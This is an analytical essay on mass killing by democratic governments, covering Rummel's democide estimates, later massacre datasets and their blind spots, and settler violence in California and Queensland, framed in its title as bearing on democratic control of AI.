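# Mass killing by democracies in colonies, wars and covert operations, and what it implies for democratic control of AI

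## What democide means and why democracies are thought to kill less

Democide is murder by government. R. J. Rummel, an American political scientist, coined the word so that he could count such killing across the twentieth century, and he concluded from his count that governments murder less when others can check their power. Power is most checked in democracies, and their treatment of their own citizens supports his conclusion, but their treatment of foreigners fits it less well. Rummel's *Death By American Bombing And Other Democide* estimates that the United States murdered about 583,000 people in the twentieth century up to 1987, of whom only about 2,000 were Americans.

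Most of the 2,000 died in lynchings and similar killings that officials joined or ignored. Among the foreigners, 372,000 died in American bombing of Japanese, German, Romanian and Hungarian cities during the Second World War, and 128,000 died in the American conquest of the Philippines at the start of the century. Most of the rest died in the wars in Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos. These numbers are rough. For the Philippines, Rummel assumed that a quarter of all Filipino deaths were murders, and other assumptions he thought reasonable give anything from 25,000 to 487,000. The total for the United States could be as high as 1,641,000. But on any of his estimates, far more victims died abroad than at home. His lowest figure for the Second World War alone, 246,000, is about sixty times his highest for domestic murders over the whole period.

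Rummel's conclusion matters to AI policy because some people argue that powerful AI is safest in democratic hands. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

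### Which deaths count

Rummel's *Definition of Democide* models the term on murder in ordinary law, which covers killing someone on purpose or through a disregard for life so reckless that it amounts to purpose, and does not excuse a noble motive. Democide is the same crime committed by a government against an unarmed person. Rummel counts massacres, killings based on race, class or politics, deaths in forced labour, and executions to fill a quota. He also counts reckless deaths, such as those of prisoners starved in camps, people on forced deportations, and famine victims from whom the authorities withhold aid. He also holds governments responsible for private killers, such as death squads, whom they encourage or tolerate. One of his wartime examples is the largely British blockade of Germany and its allies during and after the First World War, which starved civilians.

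Genocide and democide overlap. The United Nations convention of 1948 lists five acts that amount to genocide when the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The Nazi murder of the Jews was both genocide and democide. But one of the five acts is forcibly transferring a group's children to another group, which can be genocide even if nobody dies, and is then not democide. Killings can also be democide without being genocide. Soviet authorities ordered local units to kill a set number of "enemies of the people", and Rummel counts the dead as victims of democide whatever group they belonged to.

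Neither word requires a minimum number of victims, but "mass killing" usually does. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, credits the common threshold of 50,000 intentional deaths of non-combatants within five years to the political scientist Benjamin Valentino. The American air raids on Japanese cities far exceed it, since Rummel estimates that they murdered 337,000 people. The Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of future atrocities for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, would exclude those raids because it applies the term only to killing within a state. The museum's *What Constitutes a Mass Killing?* acknowledges that the question has no single right answer. But a dataset limited to killing within a state cannot include the bombing of another country's cities, so a democracy that kills mainly abroad will look better in it than it should.

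Rummel excludes few kinds of killing from democide. He leaves out executions for crimes that international opinion treats as capital, unless the government invented the charge, and rioters killed while armed. The most important exclusion for democracies is civilians who die in an attack on a military target. If bombers aim at a munitions plant and kill people nearby, Rummel considers the deaths incidental rather than murder. He also excludes villagers killed in crossfire and people killed when a navigation error causes a bomb to hit a school, unless the attackers recklessly ignored a high risk of hitting it.

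To separate murder from incidental death, Rummel relied on the Geneva Conventions and their Protocols, which prohibit attacks that do not distinguish between military objectives and civilians. One article prohibits a bombardment that treats several separate military objectives in a city as a single target, which is a fair description of area bombing, the bombing of a whole urban district. One objection is that states adopted these Protocols in 1977, more than thirty years after the raids on Hamburg, Tokyo and Hiroshima. Rummel's answer was that a killing of a kind the agreements prohibit is democide whether or not the state has signed them. A better answer is the protest with which he opened his chapter on the United States. In 1938 the American government told Japan that its bombing of non-combatants in China violated international law, so it is hard to argue that American leaders in 1945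 were unaware of the rule.

The boundary is less sharp in practice than in the definition. Rummel had to estimate how many Japanese died in precision raids on military targets, which he does not count as democide, and he judged a tenth of the total to be the most reasonable proportion. He also gave decisive weight to what the attacker was aiming at, which critics of modern air war dispute. A. Dirk Moses, in *The Problems of Genocide*, argues that drones and missiles shift risk from soldiers to civilians and lead to repeated small massacres. He adds that the United States has applied the reasoning of collateral damage in places where it was not at war, such as Pakistan and Sudan, and that its military presumes people to be combatants when in doubt. If Moses is right, a government can reduce the number of murders attributed to it by how it classifies the dead.

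### Why power kills

Rummel summarised his research as "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely", using "Power" to mean government power and the people and agencies that hold it. In *20th Century Democide*, he estimated that governments murdered almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the number who died in battle. He attributed about 138 million of these murders to totalitarian governments, which try to control the whole of social life, and about 1 per cent to democracies. He calculated the democracies' share before he raised his estimate for colonial rule from under a million to some 50 million. Few of the people democracies killed were their own citizens, and about nine in ten of those citizens died in Spain during and after its civil war, in India, or in Peru's struggle against the Shining Path guerrillas.

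Rummel thought that hatred, ideology and ethnic division lead to mass murder only where an elite has absolute or nearly absolute power. Such an elite can then use a war, an attempted coup or a famine as an excuse to begin killing. He argued that democracy obstructs this process in several ways.

Leaders in a democracy must answer to the people they might otherwise kill. Rummel wrote in *Democratic Peace Q&A* (2005) that elected leaders lose office "if they step on too many toes". A government that murders citizens makes enemies of their relatives, friends and political allies, who can vote against it.

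Other centres of power in a democracy can also block its leaders. Churches, unions, companies, parties and government departments defend their own interests, and most people belong to several groups whose demands conflict. Rummel called the result cross-pressure. An elite that wanted to murder its own citizens would have to unite behind a single, nearly fanatical aim, which is very hard in a society full of cross-pressures. Under totalitarian rule there is one hierarchy in which everyone either commands or obeys, and every serious dispute sets the rulers against the ruled.

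Free speech exposes what leaders do. Journalists can uncover a plan for murder, and officials who object can leak it, so the planners have to fear discovery before they act. Rummel thought that these conditions also create a culture of negotiation, in which people accept a defeat because they expect to win another time. In his view, murdering political opponents then becomes unthinkable, although he allowed that it might still happen in "isolated and secret corners of government".

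This is a persuasive explanation of why citizens are safe at home, and it does not depend on voters being kind. The same mechanism protects foreigners much less. A Filipino villager in 1901 could not vote against an American president, and no American party lost a supporter when he died. American institutions could help him only if a newspaper, church or politician in the United States took up his cause.

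The will of the voters is an especially uncertain protection. In Peace Magazine's *Democracies Don't Fight Democracies*, Rummel traced the idea that it restrains leaders to Immanuel Kant, who argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that people resist wars because they bear the costs and the deaths. The restraint should therefore weaken when almost all the deaths are on the other side. In *Why Does Power Kill?*, Rummel credited popular will with keeping Franklin Roosevelt from coming to Britain's military aid in 1940 and 1941, and with preventing Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon from pursuing victory in Vietnam after 1968. He also conceded that it seemed to demand the Spanish-American War of 1898, which led to the conquest of the Philippines. He called popular will a partial explanation and attributed peace inside democracies instead to cross-pressures and the culture that grows up with them.

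Rummel argued that foreign democide, meaning democide whose victims are outside the killing state's own population, reinforces his principle, because in every case the officials responsible acted in secret and lied about it while censors controlled the press. British ministers and officials, for instance, told the House of Commons that the bombing of German cities was aimed at military targets, and the policy of attacking working men's homes remained secret long after the war. On this view, the killing was done by parts of a democratic state in which democracy was not operating.

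This is partly right, but "in every case" is too strong. Rummel's evidence for American killing in the Philippines includes numerous letters from soldiers, many of them sent home, so at least some Americans could have known. The argument also risks becoming circular. If committing murder is enough to make an agency count as undemocratic, no massacre by a democracy can count against the thesis. To avoid this, one has to show that the secrecy came before the killing, and that the killing shrank or stopped once the public found out.

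### Peace between democracies

People often confuse Rummel's claim about murder with the democratic peace, the better-supported finding that established democracies almost never fight wars against each other. *An Interactive Model of the Democratic Peace* (Altman, Rojas-de-Galarreta and Urdinez, 2018) summarises earlier research as finding that democracies go to war about as often as other states, but not with one another. It quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who considered the democratic peace the closest thing to an empirical law in the study of international relations.

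Scholars disagree about why democracies fight each other less. One explanation is cultural, that democracies are used to settling disputes peacefully and extend the habit to each other. Another is institutional and resembles Rummel's account of domestic restraint, with elections, legislatures and a free press making it harder for a leader to start a war. Others argue that similarity matters more than democracy, since two autocracies also fight each other less often than an autocracy and a democracy do. A 2006 test by Bennett, reported by Altman and colleagues, partly supports both views. Compared with mixed pairs, pairs of autocracies were 35 per cent less likely to come into conflict and pairs of democracies 55 per cent less likely. But full-scale war was 82 per cent less likely between two democracies than between two autocracies.

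Altman and colleagues tried to combine the two ideas. They used a continuous democracy score from 0 to 1, whereas most earlier studies had drawn an arbitrary line between democracies and other states. For each pair of states, they calculated the average of the two scores and the difference between them. States at 1.0 and 0.8 have an average of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, while states at 0.75 and 0.05 have an average of 0.4 and a difference of 0.7. Theory suggests that the second pair is far more likely to fight. They found, consistent with this, that war was less likely the higher the average and the smaller the difference.

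The democratic peace is a finding about war between pairs of states, whereas Rummel's claim about democide concerns the unarmed people that a single state kills. He joined the two in a larger theory, arguing that a more democratic nation also has less severe foreign violence overall, less violence at home and less democide. Evidence for peace between democracies does not by itself establish those other claims. A state could avoid war with every other democracy and still massacre colonial subjects or burn the cities of a dictatorship, because neither group of victims lives in a fellow democracy. Rummel's own explanation allows for this, because *Why Does Power Kill?* describes democratic culture as encouraging governments to be accommodating towards regimes they perceive to be like themselves.

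### Where the restraints may fail

In a colony, the victims live under the power of a democratic state but cannot vote in its elections, so officials there can govern them much as an authoritarian ruler would. In the Philippines, American troops destroyed villages in areas where guerrillas were active and drove many survivors into camps, where hunger and disease killed them. Rummel also lists the British concentration camps in South Africa during the Boer War.

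In war, the victims are still further removed from the voters, who may badly want to win. Rummel wrote that war also centralises power, even in democracies, and that near-total war creates a "garrison state", which the victors only partly dismantle afterwards. Secrecy and censorship then weaken rival institutions and the press when commanders have the greatest means to kill.

Covert action, in which a government conceals its part in an operation abroad, disables democratic restraints because voters, legislators and journalists cannot object to what they do not know about. In 1973 the Chilean military, with covert American assistance, overthrew the elected government of Salvador Allende, and the new regime under General Augusto Pinochet summarily executed thousands of people. Rummel describes both the assistance and the executions. His definition of democide holds a government responsible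 for private killers it aids, such as brigands, press-gangs and secret societies, but he does not say how much blame a democracy bears for killings by another government it has helped.

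## What the statistics show about democracy and mass killing

If unchecked power leads governments to murder, the number of people they kill should rise as the checks on them weaken. Rummel's *Democracy, Power, And Democide* tested this on governments that existed between 1900 and 1987, and found a clear link between weaker checks and killing at home, but none for killing abroad. Later researchers, using other data and methods, mostly agree that fully democratic states have rarely massacred people at home since 1900, but their data leave out much of what those states did elsewhere.

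### Rummel's test

Rummel counted regimes rather than countries, so the Kaiser's Germany, the Weimar Republic and Hitler's Germany are three separate cases. He identified 432 regimes, 141 of which had committed democide. Collecting data on all of them was impractical, so he kept those 141 and added 73 that, as far as he could tell, had murdered nobody. He chose the 73 to cover different cultures, levels of wealth and forms of government. Two-thirds of the 214 regimes in his sample had committed democide, compared with one-third of all 432. The sample can therefore show which features are associated with killing, but not how often an ordinary government kills.

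Rummel's main measure, TotalPower, combines a scale of democracy with a scale of totalitarianism. A regime gets a low score if its elections are competitive and its press, churches and companies are independent, and a high score if one hierarchy controls them all. He preferred this to scales that measure only how centralised political authority is. On those scales, an absolute monarchy such as Kuwait can score as more autocratic than the Soviet Union, because the Soviet Union had a legislature, though a powerless one.

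The correlation between TotalPower and domestic democide was 0.50, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this gives the share of the variation explained, so TotalPower alone accounts for about a quarter of the differences in domestic democide between regimes. Rummel used logarithms of the death tolls so that a few enormous ones would not swamp the rest. The square of TotalPower predicted domestic democide better than TotalPower did, which means that killing rises faster and faster towards the totalitarian end. The relationship held when he took account of wealth, education, culture and ethnic diversity.

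Errors in the death tolls are unlikely to have produced this result. Rummel's highest estimate of domestic killing by democracies is below his lowest for authoritarian regimes, and his highest for authoritarian regimes is below his lowest for totalitarian ones. In 2017 the genocide scholar Barbara Harff repeated her complaint that he almost always chose figures close to the highest guesses. But if he inflated the tolls for every kind of regime, the order of the regimes would stay the same. The most conspicuous exception among the democracies is the Spanish Republic, which Rummel considered only marginally democratic and which killed many people during the civil war of 1936 to 1939.

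Foreign democide did not follow this pattern. Rummel used component analysis, which sorts measures into groups that tend to rise and fall together. Foreign democide, including bombing, formed its own group, which contained no measure of regime type. TotalPower did not help predict how many foreigners a regime murdered. The strength of the state combined with the deadliness of its wars was a better predictor.

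Rummel had predicted that regime type would make little difference to the killing of foreigners. He expected most of it to occur in wartime, when "islands of Power", protected by secrecy and official lies, can emerge even in a democracy. But finding no relationship is weak evidence for his explanation, because the result would be the same if voters did not care what happened to foreigners, or if the counts of foreign victims were too poor to reveal any pattern.

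### The colonial revision

Rummel originally counted only 870,000 murders since 1900 in all the African and Asian colonies of Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain. In the early 2000s he raised the colonial toll to about 50 million. He also added 38 million deaths from the famine in Mao's China, which he had previously not counted as murder. These changes raised his total for the twentieth century from 174 million to 262 million.

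Rummel derived the 50 million very loosely. He began with other writers' estimates of deaths under the rubber regime in the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, which range from 3 million to more than 21 million. Some of these measure the fall in population, which would include people who fled and children who were never born, and some begin in the 1880s. He then reasoned that the colonial powers used forced labour everywhere, that forced labour always kills, and that the total toll was therefore something like 50 million. He did not add up estimates for each colony, and he gave no range. The new figure is a guess at the order of magnitude, though the old one was almost certainly far too low, since it included only 25,000 deaths for the Congo Free State.

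Rummel also did not divide the 50 million among the colonial powers, and some of them, such as Portugal and Italy, were dictatorships for much of the period. So we cannot tell from his revision how many of the deaths to attribute to democracies. The table shows what different answers would imply. I calculated it from his rounded totals, starting from the 1 per cent of the original total, or about 1.7 million people, that he attributed to democracies.

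| Assumption | Killed by democracies | World total | Democracies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.7 million | 174 million | 1.0% |
| Revised total, no colonial deaths added to democracies | 1.7 million | 262 million | 0.6% |
| 10% of the colonial revision added | 6.7 million | 262 million | 2.6% |
| 25% added | 14.2 million | 262 million | 5.4% |
| 50% added | 26.7 million | 262 million | 10.2% |

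Even if democracies were responsible for half of the colonial deaths, they would account for only a tenth of all democide. Totalitarian governments, including Mao's, would still account for about two-thirds. So the revision would not change Rummel's ranking of regimes by how many people they killed. But it could multiply the democracies' toll by almost sixteen, and nearly all of the additional victims would be people who could not vote.

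The table also shows why the democracies' share of deaths is a poor measure of how they behave. They killed the same number of people in the first two rows, but their share falls from 1.0 to 0.6 per cent because Rummel attributed more deaths to others.

### Absolute power inside a democracy

After the revision, one scholar asked Rummel how his thesis could account for atrocities on that scale in the Belgian and French colonies, since Belgium and France were about as democratic as any state of their time. Rummel answered that the colonies confirmed his thesis. He said that Leopold had owned the Congo Free State and ruled it absolutely, with no part played by Belgium, and that after Belgium took over in 1908, its colonial officials went to great lengths to keep information from the public. The French colonial office controlled who could visit the French Congo and what they could say about it.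 Rummel concluded that a democracy can contain centres of near-absolute power, such as colonial administrations, armies in wartime and intelligence services like the CIA. He thought such an organisation works much like a dictatorship within its own domain.

This reply could rescue the thesis, because researchers could test it. Without knowing how many people died, they could record whether colonial officials censored reports and whether those officials had to answer legislators' questions, and then see whether the most secretive organisations killed the most. Rummel never did this. His scales describe central governments, and he acknowledged that he had not measured the islands of power within them. Without such measurements, the reply risks being circular in the same way as his argument about wartime secrecy.

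Rummel wrote that conditions in the Congo gradually improved after Belgium took over in 1908 because its legislature demanded improvements and monitored officials there. If that is right, the killing declined when outsiders began to supervise the officials, as his theory predicts. But he gave no figures for the improvement, and he thought Belgium might have been responsible for close to a million deaths after the takeover, so the legislature was at best a slow and weak check.

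The reply works less well for killings that nobody needed to hide, because telling voters about a massacre they approve of will not stop it. Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat (2006), in *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings*, point out that a majority can democratically agree to the killing of an unpopular minority. Their examples are the governments of Australia, Canada and the United States, which killed indigenous peoples.

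Rummel began by comparing types of regime, but his reply therefore leaves him able to defend only a narrower claim, that officials kill less when people outside their organisation can find out what they are doing and are able and willing to stop them. Democracies provide this check far more reliably for their own citizens than for foreigners, and more reliably in some agencies and decades than in others. The narrower claim is easier to test, because we can compare two agencies of the same state, or one agency before and after a scandal. It also means that we learn little about how safe foreigners are from a state's army or spies by knowing that the state is a democracy.

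### Two centuries of massacres

The economist William Easterly and his colleagues used existing literature to list 163 episodes of mass killing in 71 countries between 1820 and 1998. They counted only episodes with a substantial number of defenceless victims but set no minimum, so the death tolls range from a handful to many millions. For each country and decade, they compared this list with income per person and the country's democracy score on the Polity scale. The scale rates from 0 to 10 how open and competitive a country's politics is and how tightly other institutions constrain its leader.

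The correlation between democracy and massacres was +0.42 in the nineteenth century, so more democratic countries were more likely to commit them. In the twentieth century it was -0.16, and over the whole period it was close to zero, at -0.08. Easterly and colleagues attribute the nineteenth-century correlation to colonisation, since rich countries that were conquering colonies committed most of the massacres on record.

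Democracies compare much better by number of victims than by number of massacres. The most democratic quarter of the observations, with scores above 8.78, accounts for 0.1 per cent of all recorded deaths. The less democratic half accounts for about 70 million deaths. Much of this gap comes from five episodes in China, the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany, which make up 71 per cent of the total.

Democratic countries also tend to be rich, which makes it hard to tell whether democracy or wealth protects people. When Easterly and colleagues took account of income, a higher democracy score no longer made a massacre significantly less likely. The exception was a perfect score of 10 for the whole decade, which lowered the chance of a massacre by 11 percentage points from an average of 17 per cent, a cut of about two-thirds. When they also took account of civil and international wars, the estimate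 shrank to 8 points and was no longer statistically significant. That test may be too strict, because if democracies avoid massacres partly by avoiding civil wars, removing the effect of war also removes part of the effect of democracy.

The results are more favorable to democracy for the twentieth century alone, when massacres were significantly less common in the whole of the most democratic quarter. There is also some evidence that more democratic countries killed fewer people when they did commit a massacre. Easterly and colleagues do not claim that democracy caused the difference, and they warn that failing to find an effect in the middle of the scale does not prove that there is none. Still, their results give little reason to expect that moving from a score of 3 to a score of 7 would make a country commit fewer massacres.

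In most massacres by democracies, the victims could not vote, whether they lived in a colony or, like Native Americans, within the country's borders. We would expect this if elections mainly protect the people who take part in them.

Their list omits much of the killing in which democracies took part. It excludes victims of international wars, such as those killed in the bombing of German and Japanese cities. It has no entry for Britain or Belgium, and none for the United States after 1900, so it leaves out the British camps in South Africa and the American conquest of the Philippines. It includes 475,000 civilians killed between 1965 and 1972 in areas of Vietnam held by the communist-led National Liberation Front, but lists them under Vietnam, although American forces were fighting there.

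These omissions are large compared with the toll that the list does attribute to democracies. If 0.1 per cent of all recorded deaths is about 100,000 people, adding Rummel's estimates for American bombing in the Second World War and for the Philippines, which total half a million, would make the toll for the most democratic quarter about six times as large. Its share of all deaths would still be below 1 per cent.

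Another bias makes democracies look worse by comparison. A free press makes massacres harder to conceal, so the list probably misses more of those that dictatorships committed. To check whether this affected their results, Easterly and colleagues dropped the episodes with fewer than 200 victims and then those with fewer than 500, since small massacres are the easiest to hide. Their main results about the frequency of massacres did not change.

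### How an empire gets a high score

The Polity scale rates only independent states, so colonies have no score. Easterly and colleagues therefore could not treat colonies as separate cases, and they generally list massacres by colonial authorities under the ruling country. Their entries for France include between 10,000 and 80,000 people killed in Madagascar in 1947 and 1948. These deaths count under France's democracy score, which is based on politics in Paris, although the victims lived under a quite different form of rule.

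A hypothetical empire shows how much it matters whether a country's democracy score counts the people it rules abroad. The empire has 40 million people at home, whose institutions deserve a 10, and 160 million abroad, who have no say in how they are governed and deserve a 0. The average for everyone it governs is 2. A score of 10 would put the empire in the most democratic quarter of the data, while a score of 2 would put it in the quarter with the highest average number of victims.

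A score of 2 would be too harsh in one respect. Colonial subjects could not remove the government that ruled them, but voters in the colonizing country could, whereas no one can vote out a dictator. A single number cannot represent both facts, so it would be better to give each population two scores, one for its own say over the government and one for how far the people who do have a say can see and stop what officials are doing to that population. None of the studies described here does this.

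The scoring also makes it hard to say why the correlation changed sign after 1900. Democracies may have become less willing to massacre people, but they also gave up most of their colonies during the twentieth century, and their former subjects became citizens of states that were scored separately.

### Why some civil wars end in genocide

In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, Harff (2003) asked why only some state breakdowns lead to mass murder. Her study, which the CIA commissioned in 1998, covers 126 civil wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, the authorities or their rivals then committed genocide or politicide, her word for destroying a group because of its political opposition. She set no minimum number of deaths, and counts cases with only a few hundred if the killers intended to destroy the group.

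Harff compared conditions in the year before the killing began with conditions in crises that did not lead to killing. Six factors together distinguished the two with 74 per cent accuracy. They included the scale of the upheaval, a ruling ideology that excluded some group, and autocracy. When the other risk factors were present, a breakdown in an autocracy was three and a half times as likely to lead to genocide or politicide as a breakdown in a democracy. The size of that effect is doubtful. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, re-examined her model with more than ten years of new data and concluded that it does not produce a usable forecast without adjustments.

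Democracy can also prevent the crisis itself. Full democracies rarely break down, so they have almost no risk of genocide by this route. But partial democracies, especially poor ones, break down more often than autocracies. A dictatorship that becomes partly democratic may therefore go through more crises, each less likely to end in mass murder, so it is unclear whether its people are safer overall.

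Sri Lanka is Harff's main example of a democracy that murdered its own people on a large scale. In 1989 a Marxist movement called the JVP was close to defeating the government, which then let the military act without restraint. Death squads hunted down the movement's members and killed young men in the poor rural areas that supported it. By January 1990 they had killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people. Elections did not protect these citizens once the government feared for its survival.

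The political scientist Matthew Krain disputed whether concentrated power is the best predictor. In *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* (1997), he found that involvement in civil war predicted the start of genocides and politicides most consistently. Openings in the political system, which give leaders a chance to destroy their rivals, mattered more than the concentration of power. Harff similarly calls power a permissive condition rather than a root cause, and cites related findings on guerrilla wars by Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay. She notes that Saudi Arabia is one of the most authoritarian states in the world, yet its executions number only in the hundreds.

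These findings conflict with Rummel's less than they seem to. Rummel counted everyone a regime killed during its existence, while Krain asked when genocides begin. A dictator's power may stay the same for thirty years, in which case it cannot explain why the killing started in the tenth. Rummel also found that rebellion contributed to domestic democide separately from TotalPower. Plausibly, a war or coup triggers the killing and concentrated power removes the obstacles to it.

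Neither finding is much evidence about democracies that kill abroad. Harff studied governments that face collapse at home, and her design excludes governments that are secure at home and kill people elsewhere. She leaves out the killings in Angola in 1961 and 1962 because Angola was then a Portuguese colony. Her list includes politicide in Algeria in the second half of 1962, after independence, but no French killing during the preceding war. Like Easterly and his colleagues, she lists the civilians killed in South Vietnam under Vietnam's name.

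### Deaths that a dataset records as incidental

Recent research on violence against civilians relies heavily on the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), whose records begin in 1989. The *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) defines one-sided violence as the use of armed force against civilians by a government or an organised group that kills at least 25 of them in a year. The definition excludes people a government kills in its custody. When sources disagree and none is clearly the most reliable, the coders usually take the lower number.

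*The uncounted dead* (2025) argues that these data favour governments. Coders are cautious about calling an attack deliberate, and governments control much of the information about their own attacks and can keep observers away. As a result, UCDP consistently records civilian deaths from government airstrikes and shelling as battle-related or incidental. The evidence comes from Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, but the problem is general, because states own most of the world's aircraft and heavy artillery. If a rebel group shoots 300 villagers and an air force kills 300 people in a market, coders will probably record the first as a massacre and the second as part of a battle.

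In *Measurement Sophistry* (2025), Magnus Öberg, who directs UCDP, defends its categories against other critics. He explains that UCDP separates one-sided violence from wars involving a state and from fighting between non-state groups, and that all three categories include civilian deaths. UCDP would therefore still count the people in the market, but among the deaths in a war. This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to count everyone a war has killed, but it does not help someone who uses only the data on one-sided violence to compare how democracies and dictatorships treat civilians.

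The bias probably favors democracies that fight abroad mainly from the air over dictatorships whose soldiers shoot civilians at close range. Excluding killings in custody has the opposite effect, because it leaves out people whom dictatorships murder in prison. Nobody can tell from the published totals which effect is larger.

Better estimates of the number of deaths would not show whether an attack was aimed at civilians. *The underreported death toll of wars* combines a survey of UCDP's coders with a statistical model to estimate how many people probably died, given the recorded deaths and the type of violence. This can correct an undercount, but it relies on the coders' classification of the violence. Finding out whether an air force was aiming at a market requires evidence of its orders and how it chose its targets, which the government that carried out the attack usually controls.

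## Conquest, settlement and forced labour in the colonies of democracies

Intent is often easier to establish for colonial killings than for modern air campaigns, because settlers argued about the killing in their parliaments and newspapers. This evidence helps test Rummel's narrower claim, that outside scrutiny restrains officials. In California and Queensland, voters mostly knew about the killing. News from the Congo took years to reach Europe, and the British public learned the details of the Amritsar massacre of 1919 eight months later.

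### California

California's 1849 constitution gave the vote to white men. Truthout's *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide* gives the historian Benjamin Madley's count of the Indigenous people killed there after the American conquest. Vigilantes, state militiamen and soldiers killed at least 9,492 to 16,094 people between 1846 and 1873, in more than 370 massacres and hundreds of smaller killings.

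Vigilantes killed at least 6,460 Indians, according to a passage by Madley that Blakemore quotes on the History website. That is about two-thirds of Madley's lower total, but he does not think the vigilantes acted independently of the state. Settlers learned from militia expeditions that California would reward people who killed Indians, and local governments paid bounties for Indian heads. These deaths are therefore democide by Rummel's definition.

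In 1851 California's first elected governor, Peter Burnett, declared in his annual address that a "war of extermination will continue to be waged" until the Indians were extinct. According to USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, legislators voted for a loan to pay for militia operations and later for bonds to fund more expeditions. The state got ammunition from the US Army. The Nation's *Naming America's Own Genocide* reports Madley's view that elected officials were "the primary architects of annihilation" and that the federal government funded them. None of this depended on secrecy, and Burnett presumably did not expect to lose votes by announcing the war publicly.

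Madley's count of killings accounts for roughly a tenth of the fall in California's Indigenous population, which he estimates dropped from perhaps 150,000 to 30,000 between 1846 and 1870. Disease, hunger, forced labour and a fall in births caused most of the rest, though state policy contributed to these too. In 1860 the legislature legalised the indenture of Indians, which allowed settlers to raid villages for workers. In Los Angeles, census takers recorded 3,669 Indians in 1850 and 219 in 1870.

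### Queensland's Native Police

In Queensland the government ran the Native Police, the force that did much of the killing. White officers commanded small detachments of Aboriginal troopers recruited far from where they served. New South Wales created the force in 1848, and Queensland took it over on becoming a separate colony in 1859. Settlers whose sheep or cattle had been speared called in a detachment, which then "dispersed" the Aboriginal people nearby. One officer, Lieutenant Frederick Wheeler, told a parliamentary committee that dispersing meant "firing at them".

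That committee reported in 1861. The Colonial Treasurer, its spokesman in the Assembly, admitted that the police had committed "a great deal of unnecessary slaughter" on one or two occasions, according to the record of the Queensland Parliament. He still defended the force, arguing that attacks on settlers had declined and that disbanding it would be disastrous. He dismissed the accusations of a doctor who had held an inquest on the dead, because the doctor's informants were two Aboriginal men. Another member, who supported the report, said that settlers had murdered hundreds of Aboriginal people by putting arsenic and strychnine in their food. The committee recommended dismissing an officer who drank constantly and had sent an inexperienced junior out in command. Wheeler kept his post. In 1876 magistrates committed him for trial for murdering a young Aboriginal man, and he fled the colony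 while on bail.

The imperial government in London objected but did little more. In 1862 the Secretary of State for the Colonies wrote to the governor that a "savage" ought to learn from a civilised government the difference between justice and indiscriminate vengeance. The historian Jonathan Richards, in *Queensland Frontier Wars*, found no record of a reply. Regulations of 1866 applied the same law to black and white people, but Richards found little evidence that anyone enforced it. The colonial government dismissed a few officers. One lost his post after his men killed several people near Rockhampton, and his superiors regretted that he had not dispersed the group "quietly". In the 1870s, Queensland appointed commissioners to improve the condition of Aboriginal people. Their first report did not mention the Native Police, and their second advised against an inquiry, arguing that the frontier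 could not be held without an armed force.

Voters could read about this. In October 1880 a former premier, John Douglas, asked the Assembly for a commission of inquiry. Queensland Parliament's *Parliamentary Debates* record him saying that the police did "nothing else but shoot them down whenever they could get at them". He estimated that the force had cost £318,278 in twenty years, all voted by the legislature. He also read out letters from a *Sydney Morning Herald* correspondent, one of which described troopers surrounding a waterhole and shooting all fifteen men, women and children hiding in it. But Douglas still thought the northern districts would need some protective force for many years.

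Earlier in the same sitting, the House had voted 22 to 15 to consider compensating a Brisbane doctor whose property the city had damaged when it lowered a street. He had petitioned, and members had argued over whether their constituents should pay. Almost no Aboriginal people could vote, and none had a member to present a claim for them.

Estimates of the dead are much less certain than those for California. Madley added up documented killings, whereas Evans and Ørsted-Jensen (2014), in *I Cannot Say the Numbers that Were Killed*, estimated deaths from the number of police camps, how long they lasted, how often patrols went out, and surviving records of clashes and body counts. They estimated that the Native Police killed about 41,000 people between 1859 and 1897. Including killings by settlers, they put the total from the 1820s to the 1900s at 65,180 Aboriginal people, compared with about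 1,500 non-Aboriginal people.

The result depends heavily on the averages. Evans and Ørsted-Jensen assumed a camp lasted seven years, but a later team identified 165 camps and found that those with reliable dates lasted thirteen years on average. This could raise the toll from police killings alone above 60,000, according to The Conversation's *Our mapping project shows how extensive frontier violence was in Queensland*. The same method would also magnify any error in the number killed per clash, and few clashes left a body count. Richards thinks nobody will ever know the total.

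### Were self-governing settlers worse than imperial officials?

The sociologist Michael Mann argues in *The Dark Side of Democracy* that settler democracies were in some contexts more murderous than authoritarian colonial governments, and that the more control settlers had over colonial institutions, the more killing there was. He calls this the most direct relationship he has found between democratic regimes and mass murder. He reasons that democracy means rule by the people, and when "the people" comes to mean one ethnic group, other groups living on the same land become an obstacle to popular rule. Settlers also tend to believe they are strong enough to remove the others at little physical or moral risk to themselves.

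Mann aimed the argument partly at Rummel. In an earlier article with the same title, Mann (1999) criticised Rummel for minimising how many people settlers killed under constitutional governments and for never explaining the killing. The criticism is fair, because Rummel's defence of democracy relies on the claim that democracies killed in secret, and the governor of California and the Queensland Assembly spoke about the killing in public.

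Complaints from British officials support Mann's argument. In 1886 Queensland's London-appointed governor told the Colonial Office that the colony was "notably regardless of the commonest rights of humanity" in its treatment of Aboriginal people, and that successive governors had been unable to change the colonists' minds. Distant officials did not want the land for themselves and did not need the settlers' votes.

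But the origin of the Native Police counts against a strong version of the thesis. The Queensland Executive Council pointed out in an 1866 minute that New South Wales founded the force when its executive did not yet answer to the local legislature, presumably with London's approval. Unelected officials therefore created the force, and an elected parliament legalised it, paid for it and kept it going. Although London could write a rebuke, it did not stop the killing.

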